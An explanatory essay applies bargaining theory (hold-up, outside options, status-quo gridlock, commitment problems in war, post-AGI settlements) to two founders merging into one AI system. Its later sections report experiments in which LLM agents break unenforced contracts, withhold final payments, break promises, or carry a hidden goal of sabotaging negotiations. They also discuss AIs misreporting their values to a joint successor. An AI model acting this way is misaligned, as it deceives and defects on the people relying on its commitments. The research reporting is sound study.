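With more than two parties, the best owner may be someone who invests nothing. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, give the example of a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a yacht. For 100 units, the chef can learn a cuisine worth 240 to the tycoon, the only customer. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both of the others to agree and expects a third of the 240, or 80. That is less than the cost, so the chef won't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef needs only the tycoon's agreement and expects half, or 120, which is enough to make learning it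 worthwhile. If the skipper can also spend 100 to add another 240, the same reasoning applies, and both invest only if the yacht belongs to the tycoon, whom neither can do without.

Hart and Moore also find that assets which are useless apart should have one owner. If the chef owned the galley and the skipper owned the hull, the tycoon would have to bargain with both before gaining anything from investing. Founders who each keep control of one essential part of a merged system would create the same obstacle.

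Improvements to the data centre stay with the centre, unlike skills, which stay with the founder that acquired them. A sole owner could therefore keep improvements its partner paid for. Joint ownership prevents this if neither founder can use the centre without the other's consent. But Schmitz's *Investments in Physical Capital, Relationship Specificity, and the Property Rights Approach* finds that joint ownership can be best only if the investments are not too specific to the relationship. If they would be worth little elsewhere, an owner would gain little by leaving with them, and it may be better to give control to whoever invests most productively. This could well be true of a system designed around both founders' resources.

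These predictions assume that founders split the gains over their fallbacks. Moore acknowledges that they can change radically under the outside-option principle, as de Meza and Lockwood showed in 1998. Suppose A could get 70 units from its data centre, but only by leaving for good. B must give A 70 and keeps everything above that, so if spending x on training adds 8√x to output, B spends the best amount, 16 units. If A's option were only 20, the founders would split output equally and B would spend 4. A's ownership therefore motivates B but not A, which gets 70 anyway and has no reason to train engineers in skills it couldn't take with it.

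### Effort that goes into leaving

A founder that gives equal weight to inside and outside returns may invest in its outside option even when the merger would gain more from the investment. Suppose one of founder A's researchers could add 4 units to joint output or 5 units to what A's private backup system would earn during a dispute. A gains half of either amount, which is 2 units from joint work or 2.5 units from the better bargaining terms that a stronger backup brings. A therefore assigns the researcher to the backup, which the founders never use as long as they agree, and the merger loses 4 units of output.

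If both founders can do this, their efforts may cancel out. Suppose each can spend 6 units per period on a backup that raises its fallback from 20 to 40. If only A does so, A gets 60 − 6 = 54 units and B gets 40. Each founder does better by paying for a backup, whatever the other does, but if both pay, they split the output equally again and each is left with 44, compared with 50 if neither had a backup.

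Under the outside-option principle, neither founder would pay for a backup worth 40 that it could use only by leaving the merger for good.

Owning an asset can make the problem worse, because ownership motivates a founder by improving its fallback. If A's researchers could build the backup only in A's data centre, they would return to joint work if the centre were transferred to B. A founder may therefore work harder for the merger after losing an asset.

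Decisions about where to live can cause similar trouble for two-earner couples. Suppose that spouses A and B produce 100 units together where they live now and have fallbacks of 20 each. Moving to another city for A's career would raise their joint output to 110, but A's fallback would rise to 50 and B's would fall to 10. If they split the gains over their fallbacks equally, A would get 75 after the move and B would get 35. B gets 50 now, so B will refuse to move. A could promise B 55, but B has no way to hold A to that promise once they have moved. Choices about education, children and paid work can also shift bargaining power between spouses, so couples may make these choices inefficiently too.

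Founders would face B's problem if they put their data centre in A's territory. A could pay B beforehand, but the payment would have to cover every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing 15 units per period from now on costs B 150 units. A's gain of 25 per period is worth 250, so both could benefit from a deal if A can raise the money.

### Investments that a partner could seize

A founder's effort can also strengthen its partner's outside option. In *Dynamic relational contracts under complete information*, Thomas and Worrall (2018) study two parties who invest in every period and can each seize some of the joint output. The more one party invests, the more the other could take.

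In the opening example, effort that costs x units produces 2√x units. The best effort is 1 unit each, which leaves a total surplus of 2 units per period. Either party can seize everything its partner has produced, but it loses its own output and they never cooperate again. Suppose the parties are founders A and B, who don't mind risk and have a discount factor of 0.6. Full effort forever is worth 5 units in total. Each founder could seize 2 units, so both will make full effort only if each expects at least 2 of the 5.

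Suppose A joined on poor terms, worth only 1 unit to it. If B made full effort, A would seize the 2 units B produced. B therefore starts with an effort of 0.25, which gives A only 1 unit to seize. A makes full effort and has a net loss of half a unit in the first period. From the second period on, both make full effort and split the surplus equally, so each expects 2.5 units. At a discount factor of 0.6, A's 2.5 units are worth 1.5 in the first period, and subtracting the initial loss leaves the 1 unit A was promised.

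B could have gotten full effort from the start by offering A terms worth 2 units, but that would leave B with 3 units instead of the 3.75 it gets from the slower plan. The early inefficiency arises because the founder can impose poor terms on its partner and then can't trust that partner with much.

Economists call this pattern backloading, because the weaker party's rewards come late. Thomas and Worrall prove that it holds generally when the parties are indifferent to risk but can't receive negative payouts. The weaker party may get nothing at first and even work more than the efficient amount, since the extra output makes up for the better terms its partner must give it later. This phase ends after a finite time, and from then on the surplus is as large as it can be without tempting either party to seize output.

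The relationship becomes fully efficient only if the founders are patient enough, which in this example means a discount factor of at least 0.5. At 0.4, the best they can do is an effort of 0.64 each, which gives each of them 0.96 units per period instead of 1, however long they stay together.

The outcome is more complicated if the parties dislike risk and their circumstances keep changing. When B becomes able to seize more, A can keep it in the merger by giving it a larger share, as the updating rule for outside options requires. But A can also invest less, so that B has less to seize. This keeps the shares steadier but reduces output. Thomas and Worrall find that the parties generally keep giving up output for steadier shares indefinitely, unless a fully efficient plan is self-enforcing. Unlike under the updating rule, the terms still depend on earlier events even after a threat to leave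 has forced a change.

### Refusing a change that everyone wants

Founders can also weaken their bargaining position by agreeing to a policy change. Suppose the merged system is running at low security when a wave of cyberattacks begins. High security would be worth 6 units to A and 2 to B this period. The attacks will be over by next period, when high security would still be worth 5 units to A but would leave B 5 units worse off. Whichever policy is in force stays until both founders agree to replace it.

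B expects A to veto a return to low security. At a discount factor of 0.9, B compares a gain of 2 now with a future loss worth 4.5, and refuses to switch to high security. The system stays at low security during the attacks, although both founders would prefer high security. B would accept the switch if A could pay B 3 units, so the problem is worst for founders who can't easily compensate each other.

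*Dynamic collective choice with endogenous status quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2016) shows that parties in this situation disagree more often than they would under a fixed default. The 2011 version (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) gives the example of a government budget. In a recession everyone may want more spending, but fiscal conservatives resist it because they expect their opponents to veto later cuts. In a boom the opponents resist cuts because they expect the conservatives to veto later increases.

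The fear of losing a good default reinforces itself. If founders expect to disagree often, whatever they adopt will last longer, so each has more reason to hold out for the default it prefers. Holding out then makes them disagree even more often. In a numerical example from the 2011 version, two parties choose between the same two policies in every period, and random events shift both parties' preferences in the same direction. Their preferences conflict 34 percent of the time, but they vote for different policies 77 percent of the time. Both prefer the same policy on average, but one still defends the other policy because it wants that policy whenever they disagree, which is the only time the default matters.

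Patience makes this worse because patient parties care more about later defaults. The published article shows that even parties with almost identical preferences can reach complete gridlock if they are patient enough. This is an important exception to the way patience helps founders keep promises in repeated games.

Making a policy harder to adopt than to drop can keep it in force longer. In an example from Dziuda and Loeper, three voters keep a policy called L in force 69 percent of the time under majority rule. If the voters considered only the present, requiring unanimity to adopt L but only a majority to drop it would reduce this to 55 percent. But voters who look ahead know that L would be hard to bring back, so its supporters resist dropping it, and L stays in force more than 99.9 percent of the time.

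A fixed default removes the incentive to hold out, because accepting a policy today no longer affects what happens if the founders disagree tomorrow. Automatic expiry works the same way. If high security lapses after one period unless both founders renew it, B accepts it during the attacks and gains 2 units. Dziuda and Loeper prove that some fixed default, if it can vary with circumstances, gives the parties a total payoff at least as large as they would get if each policy became the next default. But one party may still lose, so they may fight over which default to fix. A single default for all circumstances can also do slightly worse than a changing one when conditions persist for a long time.

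A rule that keeps the old plan in force during disputes also makes founders wary of any new policy that might outlast its purpose, which complicates the case for the rule. A charter could keep the division of output in force and let emergency policies expire.

### What a long-term agreement can solve

If the founders could sign an agreement that nobody could reopen or leave, A would gain nothing from a better fallback, so neither founder would pay for a backup. The agreement could also specify high security during attacks and low security afterwards, so B would not have to fear a veto.

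Hold-up is harder to prevent. A permanent 50–50 split doesn't help, because A still gets only half of what its training adds and so spends only 4 units. If A paid B a fixed amount and kept the rest, A would spend the full 16, but B would have no reason to train its own engineers. Sharing costs gives both enough reason to train. If B pays half of A's training bill, A keeps 4√x and pays x/2, and again spends 16. But the system must then verify what A spent on training, and the hold-up arose because that kind of information was missing.

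Letting the founders amend the agreement by joint consent changes little if it stays in force while they negotiate. B will refuse to extend high security beyond the attacks, and neither founder will give up part of its share just because the other has built a backup. An amendment can undo B's payment for A's training only if A agrees.

Founders who are free to leave again have an incentive to spend on outside options, at least if they can raise the value of those options above their current share. A scheduled renegotiation may have the same effect, with founders competing to build up their outside options before the date. The founders could ban private outside options, but they would have to be able to detect them.

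Patient founders that are free to leave can still overcome hold-up, as in Thomas and Worrall's model, but only if seizing output has lasting consequences. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6 and the founders bargain afresh as equals after every seizure, returning to an even split. A founder that seizes output gets 2 units that period instead of 1 and loses nothing later, so neither founder will invest.

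They can avoid this without threatening to end the merger. After A seizes output, A could work for one period without pay while B contributes nothing. A's terms could then improve gradually, as they would for a founder that had joined in a weak position. This arrangement is worth nothing to A and almost 4 units to B. B would get only 2.5 from an immediate return to an even split, so it has good reason to insist on the punishment.

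## Large shifts in power, early settlement and review dates

When a founder's position improves a little, the merger can continue with adjusted weights. A large and sudden change can end it, even if both founders expect the change and both lose by breaking up. The founder about to become stronger cannot credibly promise to limit its later demands, so its partner may break the deal before losing its advantage.

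Political scientists developed this argument to explain why states fight when some deal would leave both better off. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons. States may misjudge each other, because each can gain by misrepresenting its strength. Or they may have a commitment problem, in which both know of a better deal but can't trust each other to keep it.

### Breaking up while the odds are good

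Suppose either founder can force a break-up, in which A and B fight over the system's assets and the winner keeps whatever survives. This example counts the merger's output as 1 per period instead of 100, so at a discount factor of 0.9 the merger is worth 10. A break-up leaves 8 for the winner and nothing for the loser. B is stronger and would win with probability 0.7, so a break-up is worth 5.6 to B and 2.4 to A. Both would prefer any permanent division that gave B between 56 and 76 percent of the output to a break-up.

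Now suppose both know that A's chance of winning will jump from 0.3 to 0.7 next period and stay there. From then on A can get 5.6 by fighting and will accept nothing less, so B can count on at most 4.4. Even if A gives up all of this period's output, B gets only

1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96.

This is less than 5.6, so B breaks up the merger now. If A's chance next period is q, the most A can credibly offer is 1 + 0.9 × (10 − 8q), or 10 − 7.2q. No credible offer keeps B in the merger if q is above about 0.61.

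Powell (2006) gives the general condition in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Take the discounted value of what the rising party could seize by force next period and subtract what it could seize now. Bargaining breaks down when this difference is larger than the surplus from staying together. In the example, the difference is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64, which exceeds the surplus of 2.

The founders are more likely to stay together if power shifts slowly. If A's chance rises to 0.7 in three equal steps, A can let B have all the output for three periods. Together with the 4.4 that follows, this is worth 5.92 to B, so B stays. If the rise takes only two steps, B can get at most 5.46 and still leaves, although neither step alone meets Powell's condition. A shift that meets the condition is enough to cause a break-up, but several smaller shifts can also cause one when the founder gaining power can offer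 only current output.

A could solve the problem with savings or a loan. When A's chance jumps to 0.7, B is only 0.64 short. A would pay that because it would still end up with 4.4, compared with 2.4 from a break-up now.

### Fear of the later peace

Fearon explains that the declining side fights because of the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown stronger. B therefore has a reason to fight even though it has judged A's strength and motives correctly, and even if it does not fear that A will attack later.

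Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. A stronger Russia could have pushed harder in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and Austria would have had to accept it. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Fearon also uses the crisis to illustrate bluffing and misjudgement, so we can't use it to separate out the effect of the commitment problem. Long civil wars are better evidence. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of war, both sides usually understand each other's strength and resolve, yet keep fighting.

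A rising founder can gain by limiting its own strength. If A keeps its chance of winning at 0.6 instead of 0.7, it can credibly offer B up to 5.68, and B stays. A then expects at least 4.32 instead of the 2.4 it would get from an immediate break-up. A might limit its strength by placing some of its new data centres under B's control. Fearon sees a similar purpose in the old diplomatic practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too.

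Powell shows that the same mechanism explains two other ways bargains fail. One is an advantage to striking first. Suppose the founders are equally strong, but a founder that locks its partner out of the system without warning wins with probability 0.65. Each can then expect 0.65 × 8 = 5.2 by striking first, and no division of 10 gives both that much. A founder that keeps talking gives its partner the chance to strike, which is itself a sudden shift in power.

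The other arises when the parties bargain over the sources of power themselves. If B gives up some of its data centres, A becomes stronger and can demand more. In Fearon's 1996 model, the parties still don't fight as long as each small concession shifts power only slightly, and one side gives way bit by bit. But if the concessions reach a point where power jumps, even a small jump can lead patient parties to fight. In a merger, the voting share that completes a majority might cause such a jump.

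A declining founder can also use its last period of strength without leaving. Powell includes a study of politicians who expect to lose office and protect their policies from their successors, even though this makes the policies work somewhat less well. B could similarly write rigid rules into the merged system while it still controls the design.

### Settling before anyone knows who will win

As with the prize of unknown value, founders can gain more by agreeing before they know which of them will be better placed. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, uses this point to argue for some early agreements about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI).

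In its main example, either the United States or China will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to take almost everything. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both powers have logarithmic utility, so a tenfold increase is worth the same to each however much it already has. If the United States wins with probability p, it values the race as much as a guaranteed 10<sup>4p</sup> units. At even odds, that is only 100 units for each power, so both would do far better by agreeing to take 5,000 each.

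The surplus is what remains after each side has received just enough to make it sign:

10,000 − 10<sup>4p</sup> − 10<sup>4(1−p)</sup>.

| Chance that the United States wins | Surplus in units | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98.0% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 879 | 8.8% |

Both sides would accept an even split as long as each has at least about an 8 percent chance. If the United States had a 99 percent chance, it would demand about 91 percent of the resources.

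Forethought argues that the expected surplus can only shrink. If both sides use all the information they have, their best estimate of tomorrow's odds is today's odds. But the surplus curve bends downwards, so a move towards certainty lowers the surplus by more than an equally likely move the other way raises it. If the odds are even now and news will push them to 90–10 in one direction or the other, the surplus will fall from 9,800 to 6,016 whichever side the news favours.

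The same is true when one side is already ahead. Suppose the United States has a 90 percent chance, and next year's news will change it to 99 or 81 percent with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 now and will be 879 or 8,256 next year, an average of about 4,568.

The leading side may still want to wait. If the two powers always split the surplus equally, the United States gets 6,989 units by settling now and either 9,560 or 5,866 by waiting. It values that gamble the same as a certain 7,488, so it prefers to wait. China would get 3,011 by settling now and values its side of the gamble at only 1,349. But China can offer to settle now at the average of the two later divisions, which gives the United States 7,713 and China 2,287. Both prefer this to waiting.

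This last step doesn't depend on the surplus formula, which is in units rather than utility. Waiting doesn't improve either side's prospects in the race, since expected utility is 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. Settling early is better because risk-averse sides both prefer the average of several possible divisions to a gamble among them.

Parties can also gain from early deals when they will be rich or poor together but differ in their attitude to risk. In another of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will either both have 100 units or both have 10, with equal probability. Bob dislikes risk, while Annie is indifferent to it. Bob promises Annie 30 units if they turn out rich, and Annie promises Bob 8 if they turn out poor. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66 units. Bob's prospects were worth as much to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the deal raises that to 35.5. They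 have to sign before they learn how rich they are, because afterwards whoever had to give up units would have no reason to agree.

### Will the winner keep the deal?

The size of the surplus depends heavily on how much the parties dislike risk. If each power cared only about its average number of units, an even chance of 10,000 would be as good as a sure 5,000, and the deal would create no surplus.

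The two sides must also agree on the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 95 percent, each would demand about 6,310 units, for a total of 12,619. Fearon describes such a disagreement in 1904, when Russian leaders were almost certain they would defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan knew more about both armies but couldn't prove its strength without giving away its plans.

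The most doubtful assumption is that the winner will keep its promise. Once the United States or China can take everything, keeping to the even split means giving up 5,000 units, and the formula gives the winner no reason to do so. By Powell's reasoning, the winner can't credibly promise to leave the loser more than the loser could secure by force, which by then is next to nothing. The model therefore assumes that the promise will be enforced, without explaining how.

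Forethought treats this as an unsolved problem. Sanctions and a damaged reputation would hardly deter a state that no longer needs anyone's cooperation. The two powers could instead grow in step, so that neither gets far enough ahead to win with a single betrayal. Each would need to see what the other was building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 worked partly in this way, because limiting defences kept each superpower vulnerable to the other. Growing in step also fits Powell's condition, because it keeps each shift in power small. Forethought thinks this approach could fail if a country can build the decisive technology quickly and in secret. It is unsure whether a deal could hold but is more hopeful than not, partly because AI systems might enforce the terms.

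If signing a deal leaves the race unchanged, even a small chance that the winner will honour it makes both sides better off. But a country that trusts the deal may compete less hard. Suppose this would cut China's chance of winning from 50 to 25 percent if the deal collapsed. China should then sign only if it thinks the deal has at least a 37 percent chance of surviving.

### Reasons to wait

Forethought's main worry about early deals is that people will make them before they are wise enough. Every insurance deal has a loser in hindsight, and both sides accept that when they sign. Regret is more serious when a party realises that it reasoned poorly even given what it knew at the time. For instance, someone might sell a claim to future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have.

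In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. A party that understands the value of what is at stake could exploit an early deal in the same way.

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* puts more weight on keeping options open. It suggests delaying decisions about who governs space and making new global governance arrangements explicitly temporary. This seems to conflict with the case for early deals, but less so if the parties settle their shares and leave open how to use them.

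Suppose founders A and B have logarithmic utility and produce 100 units per period. By next period they will have learned to produce 120, but one of them will have gained enough bargaining power to get 90 percent of output in a new bargain. A and B are equally likely to be the stronger founder.

- If they fix both the division and the production plan now, each gets a steady 50 units.
- If they leave both open, each gets either 108 or 12 units, which is only as good as a steady 36.
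- If they fix an even division and leave the plan open, each gets 60.

Leaving everything open would be as good as fixing everything only if learning raised output to 167 units. The third option does best here because both founders want the plan that produces the most. If they disagree about what the system is for, the stronger founder could use later talks about the plan to take back what it gave up in the division. The founders might also come to regret the division, so they may want a way to correct it.

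### Setting a date

The founders could fix their shares permanently, or let the agreement lapse on a set date unless they renew it. They could also settle in stages. Forethought describes a first deal that covers only the resources likely to be useful within 20 years and commits the parties to negotiate the rest near the end of that period.

A review date removes part of the insurance. Suppose that soon after the founding, one founder permanently gains the upper hand, and any new bargain will give it 90 of the 100 units. At the founding, each founder is equally likely to be the one that gains it. The table shows the steady share that a founder with logarithmic utility would value as much as each arrangement.

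| Arrangement | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent even split | 50 | 50 |
| Even split that lapses after 20 periods | 47.0 | 32.9 |
| Even split that lapses after 10 periods | 41.8 | 31.5 |
| Even split that lapses after 5 periods | 37.0 | 30.8 |
| Even split for one period only | 31.6 | 30.2 |

For impatient founders, an agreement that lasts 20 periods is almost as good as a permanent one. Patient founders lose most of the protection, because nearly everything they care about happens after those 20 periods. Dividing the problem into stages has the same weakness if most of the resources become usable only later.

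The review date also gives founders a reason to race to build backup systems, as they would if they bargained afresh every period. Suppose building a backup in the last period before the new talks uses 40 units and raises its owner's share by 10 units in every later period. At a discount factor of 0.9, that increase is worth 90 units, so both founders build a backup and neither gains. Twenty periods before the date, the same increase would be worth only about 12 units, so neither would build one. Forethought warns that such a race could make the original deal unravel before it expires.

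Fixed terms can make a break-up more likely before they are renegotiated. When A's chance of winning rose to 0.7 in three steps, B stayed because it could have all the output for three periods. If the founders instead fix an even split until a renegotiation in the fourth period, B gets half of the output until then and at most 4.4 afterwards. At the start, this is worth at most 4.56 to B, which is less than the 5.6 it gets by breaking up the merger immediately, so it does.

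Temporary terms may still be the only ones that cautious parties will sign. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions should need reauthorisation after some time. Its model is Intelsat, the American-led project that built the first global communications satellite network. Intelsat began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and these took effect four years later. The founders of a merged system could be very unequal in power by the end of such a period.

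### Reviewing or cancelling a deal

A review doesn't have to put the whole agreement at risk. If the old plan stays in force during the talks, the stronger founder can't use the review to demand 90 percent. But such a review also does little for a founder with a legitimate complaint about its share. A review that gives founders a new right to leave lets their outside options affect the bargaining again.

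Forethought suggests that parties could agree to a voiding clause, which would be triggered by a mistake rather than a date. The clause would cancel their deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, decides that the deal was badly conceived given what they knew when they signed. Courts already cancel some contracts because of duress, mistake or grossly unfair terms, but not because of poor judgement alone. A voiding clause would extend cancellation to poor judgement, and whoever is losing from the deal would have a strong incentive to call it a mistake.

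Even if the judge wrongly cancelled one sound agreement in ten after the first period, the permanent even split in the table would still be worth about 47.5 units to patient founders, compared with 32.9 for one that lapsed after 20 periods. This assumes that the judge's errors are rare and that the stronger founder can't influence them. A voiding clause also can't help if a change of values later makes a sensible deal look unattractive.

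Forethought's other safeguards include a test of whether the parties understand the deal and a cap on what they can stake, such as 10 percent of each person's eventual claim. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a short summary of the paper, treats such safeguards as a condition for encouraging early deals. A cap limits the damage from a foolish deal, but it also limits the insurance. If two powers shared only a tenth of what they might win, the loser would still have little.

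### The Antarctic Treaty's review clause

Forethought cites the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, as a precedent for staged renegotiation. It suggests that the review provision may have made the treaty possible, because the signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be.

The treaty's text, in the National Archives of Australia's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), makes the review optional. Once the treaty has been in force for 30 years, any party with a vote at its regular meetings may request a conference to review how it is working. The treaty has no expiry date, so it continues if no party requests a review, and its preamble refers to using Antarctica for peaceful purposes "for ever".

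A review conference can approve an amendment by majority if that majority includes most of the parties with a vote at the regular meetings. *America on the Ice* (Klotz, 1990) describes this as amendment by majority approval alone. Under the text, however, the amendment takes effect only when all the voting parties have ratified it, so any one of them can block it and keep the old terms in place. If an amendment hasn't taken effect within two years, any party may give notice that it is leaving, and its departure takes effect two years after the notice.

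Many people mistook the review for an expiry date. Beck's *Fifty years on* says that *The Times* reported in 1959 that the treaty would run for 30 years, and that even two diplomats who had helped negotiate it later wrote that it would end in 1991. That year, the parties celebrated the treaty's success. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, notes that nobody called a review conference and that the treaty went 60 years without a formal amendment. People have made a similar mistake about the later ban on Antarctic mining. The Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* reports that governments passed a resolution partly to correct the belief that the ban expires in 2048.

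The treaty is a poor test of staged renegotiation because its terms continued by default and nobody used the clause. It is also weak evidence that the clause made agreement possible. Beck quotes John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly 30 years and thought the parties signed because of what they stood to lose without a treaty.

The evidence of a race before 1991 is weak. Thirteen more states gained a vote at the treaty's meetings between 1977 and 1989, according to Klotz's list of members. Some may have wanted influence over a possible review, but the parties were also negotiating rules for mining in those years, which was reason enough to want a vote.

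Another article of the treaty removed one incentive to race. Nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim to territory, and no state may make a new claim. Building ten research stations wouldn't improve a country's legal position at a later conference. A merger's charter could include a similar rule that nothing a founder builds before a review will count towards its share. That rule would restrain the founders only if they couldn't use what they had built to leave the merger or stop the system.

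## What changes when the parties share one AI system

Economic models of renegotiation describe separate parties that each keep their own assets, can stop cooperating, hide part of what they do and rely on someone else to enforce their agreements. Founders who put everything into one AI system change all four conditions, though rarely completely.

### Leaving after the founders pool their assets

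Before the merger, founders A and B could each get 20 units alone. If they hand all their data centres, staff and money to the system, a founder that leaves gets nothing, so it will stay for any share above zero. The updating rule for outside options then never changes the weights, because nobody can credibly threaten to leave.

This also removes a founder's protection. A no longer has to offer B 20 units to keep it in the merger, so B depends entirely on the charter and on whoever can change it.

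Founders could take this step gradually. Forethought suggests that two powers could centralise their duplicated functions and so become increasingly interdependent. Its example is the European Union, whose early members merged trade policy, competition regulation and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make conflict less thinkable. Each such step makes leaving harder, but the member that would lose least by leaving has the strongest position when negotiating the next one.

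A founder may also regain the option to leave if it held back a reserve, finds an outside ally, or copies the merged system, which anyone with access to the software can do. Suppose A and B produce 100 units together, and either could leave with a copy and some hardware and produce 45 alone. Both would stay only if each received at least 45. If a copy became good enough to produce 55 units while joint output stayed at 100, no division would keep both. Founders who want to rule out exit therefore have to protect the system's code from each other as well as from outsiders.

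### Delegates who can only obstruct

Founders who cannot leave can still hold up decisions. Their bargaining power depends on what each receives during a dispute, so a charter that keeps the old plan running removes much of that power. But new projects still need agreement, and a delegate may block them to win a concession or because its founder wants the merger to fail.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models handle such a delegate. Five AI agents went through 20 negotiations in a row, each over five issues such as budget and location. A deal needed four of the five votes, and the agents had 15 rounds to reach one. One agent had a hidden goal of making every negotiation fail. Whenever it voted no, the other four had to agree unanimously for a deal to pass.

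Every negotiation had a possible deal that met the minimum demands of all four honest agents, but groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or Grok 4.1 Fast reached agreement in only 36.5 to 47 percent of them. When two of the honest agents were hard bargainers, only about a tenth of the honest agents' proposals that met all four minimums passed. Some agents held out for more, and others voted no because they assumed the obstructor would block the deal anyway.

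In versions where the agents rated each other after every negotiation, more than 80 percent of the ratings put the obstructor last by the fifth negotiation. The ratings alone did not significantly raise agreement. When Sarker and colleagues also told the agents how to use the ratings, agreement among Grok agents rose by as much as 23 points, to 68.5 percent.

Other models did much better without any ratings. DeepSeek V4 Flash reached agreement 94.5 percent of the time, so the low rates reflect a weakness of particular models. A failed vote would also do less harm to a merged system if its old plan kept running. Founders could weaken an obstructor further by requiring only three votes out of five, but then any three voters could impose a plan on the other two.

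### Reading the other founder's code

Founders that are AIs might be able to inspect each other's code, which parties in the standard models cannot do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes games in which each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before acting. The two programs are in program equilibrium if neither player could expect to gain by submitting a different one.

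Suppose founders A and B face the earlier prisoner's dilemma over secretly diverting computing power. Both submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both then cooperate and gain 2 units each. If A submits anything else, B's program defects and A gets at most 0. Cooperation therefore works even in a single round, whereas founders who relied on threats needed a discount factor of at least 1/3.

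Comparing texts is a fragile test, because changing a single comment makes it fail. A program that works out what the other will do is more flexible but harder to write. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the top finishers in a 2013 tournament ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was unreliable. AI has since made such analysis easier. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) provides computer-checked proofs of the outcome for every pair of programs in a library of eight. People wrote some of the proofs, and an AI agent built on Claude models wrote others.

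Those programs are short and contain explicit rules. Nobody writes down the values of a large neural network, which are probably spread across billions of learned numbers. An AI might be able to isolate the parts of its network that encode its preferences. Two AIs could then train a successor on a weighted average of those parts' outputs. This would fail if the preferences are too entangled with everything else the network does. Founders could instead state their aims in ordinary language, as players do in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, where a language model reads and applies the strategies. The founders would then have to trust the model that interprets their aims.

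A joint successor is easier to check, but a founder can misreport its values to get better terms. The successor may then faithfully pursue the misreported values, and inspecting it would not reveal the misreporting. Human founders might also reject a fair deal because they don't recognise their own wishes in a function presented as a fair average of theirs and a rival's.

### Why the founders want an enforcer

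Experiments with AI agents suggest that founders should not rely on their delegates to keep promises. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja and Zimmermann (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts over 11 simulated weeks. The customer's payments and the supplier's deliveries fell in different weeks. Nothing forced either party to comply, and they could not renegotiate.

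The models broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role, even though their programmed partner kept it as long as they did. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it was the customer, and it typically withheld the last payment after receiving all the goods. The models broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet.

These agents had instructions to maximise their own utility. When Sajja and Zimmermann told them not to be the first to break a contract, or gave them institutional incentives such as the prospect of dealing with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. Founders can influence how honest their own delegate is, but each has to worry about the instructions its partner has given.

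Automatic enforcement helps. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tests two copies of the same model in a game where players cross a board of coloured squares and pay for each step with a chip of that colour. Each player has chips of mainly one colour, so they often need each other's help. When they could only promise to pay for each other's steps, the six models broke 32 percent of their promises on average, ranging from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for a small Qwen model.

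Some pairs could first negotiate a contract that a program then carried out. A player that could not deliver a promised chip scored zero. These contracts raised the pairs' joint score from 77 to 89 percent of the maximum. On boards where only one player could finish alone, the weaker player's score rose by 68 percent, while the stronger player's did not rise significantly. A founder with a good outside option may therefore see little reason to accept a program that enforces contracts.

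It also mattered whether the contract was written in code or prose. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79 percent of games with a contract in code, 61 percent with no contract, and 46 percent with a prose contract enforced by a language model. Players with a prose contract often refused further trades because they thought the contract already covered what they needed. A charter in plain language could lead delegates to make the same mistake.

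These contracts had an outside enforcer, which powerful founders may lack. Forethought considers two substitutes:

- **Separate devices.** Each side gives an AI system the authority to punish breaches, including breaches by the side that built it. The other side has to verify that the device works as promised.
- **A joint enforcer.** The parties build one system strong enough to deter either of them. Human versions of this idea fail partly because everyone would fight to control the enforcer. Forethought thinks an AI enforcer could be tamper-proof and easier to verify, because the parties would design its motives together.

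A merged system is a joint enforcer that also holds the founders' assets, so it can give A fewer units instead of threatening A with a fine. But this works only if the founders can verify the system's goals. Human leaders may also refuse to trust an untested mechanism.

### Orders that every founder gives

An enforcer that obeys the founders' unanimous orders can protect them from each other, but it cannot hold them to terms they all want to drop, such as the five-period shutdown for secret diversion. A system that refuses unanimous orders to drop terms will carry out the threatened shutdown, but it will also refuse when the founders have discovered a mistake in the charter.

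The experiment in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how large a loss the power to renegotiate can cause. A seller can spend 8 units adapting a product for one buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from 10 to 22. The product is worthless to anyone else. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol played this game under several contracts, including two that differed only in whether the buyer could propose a new price.

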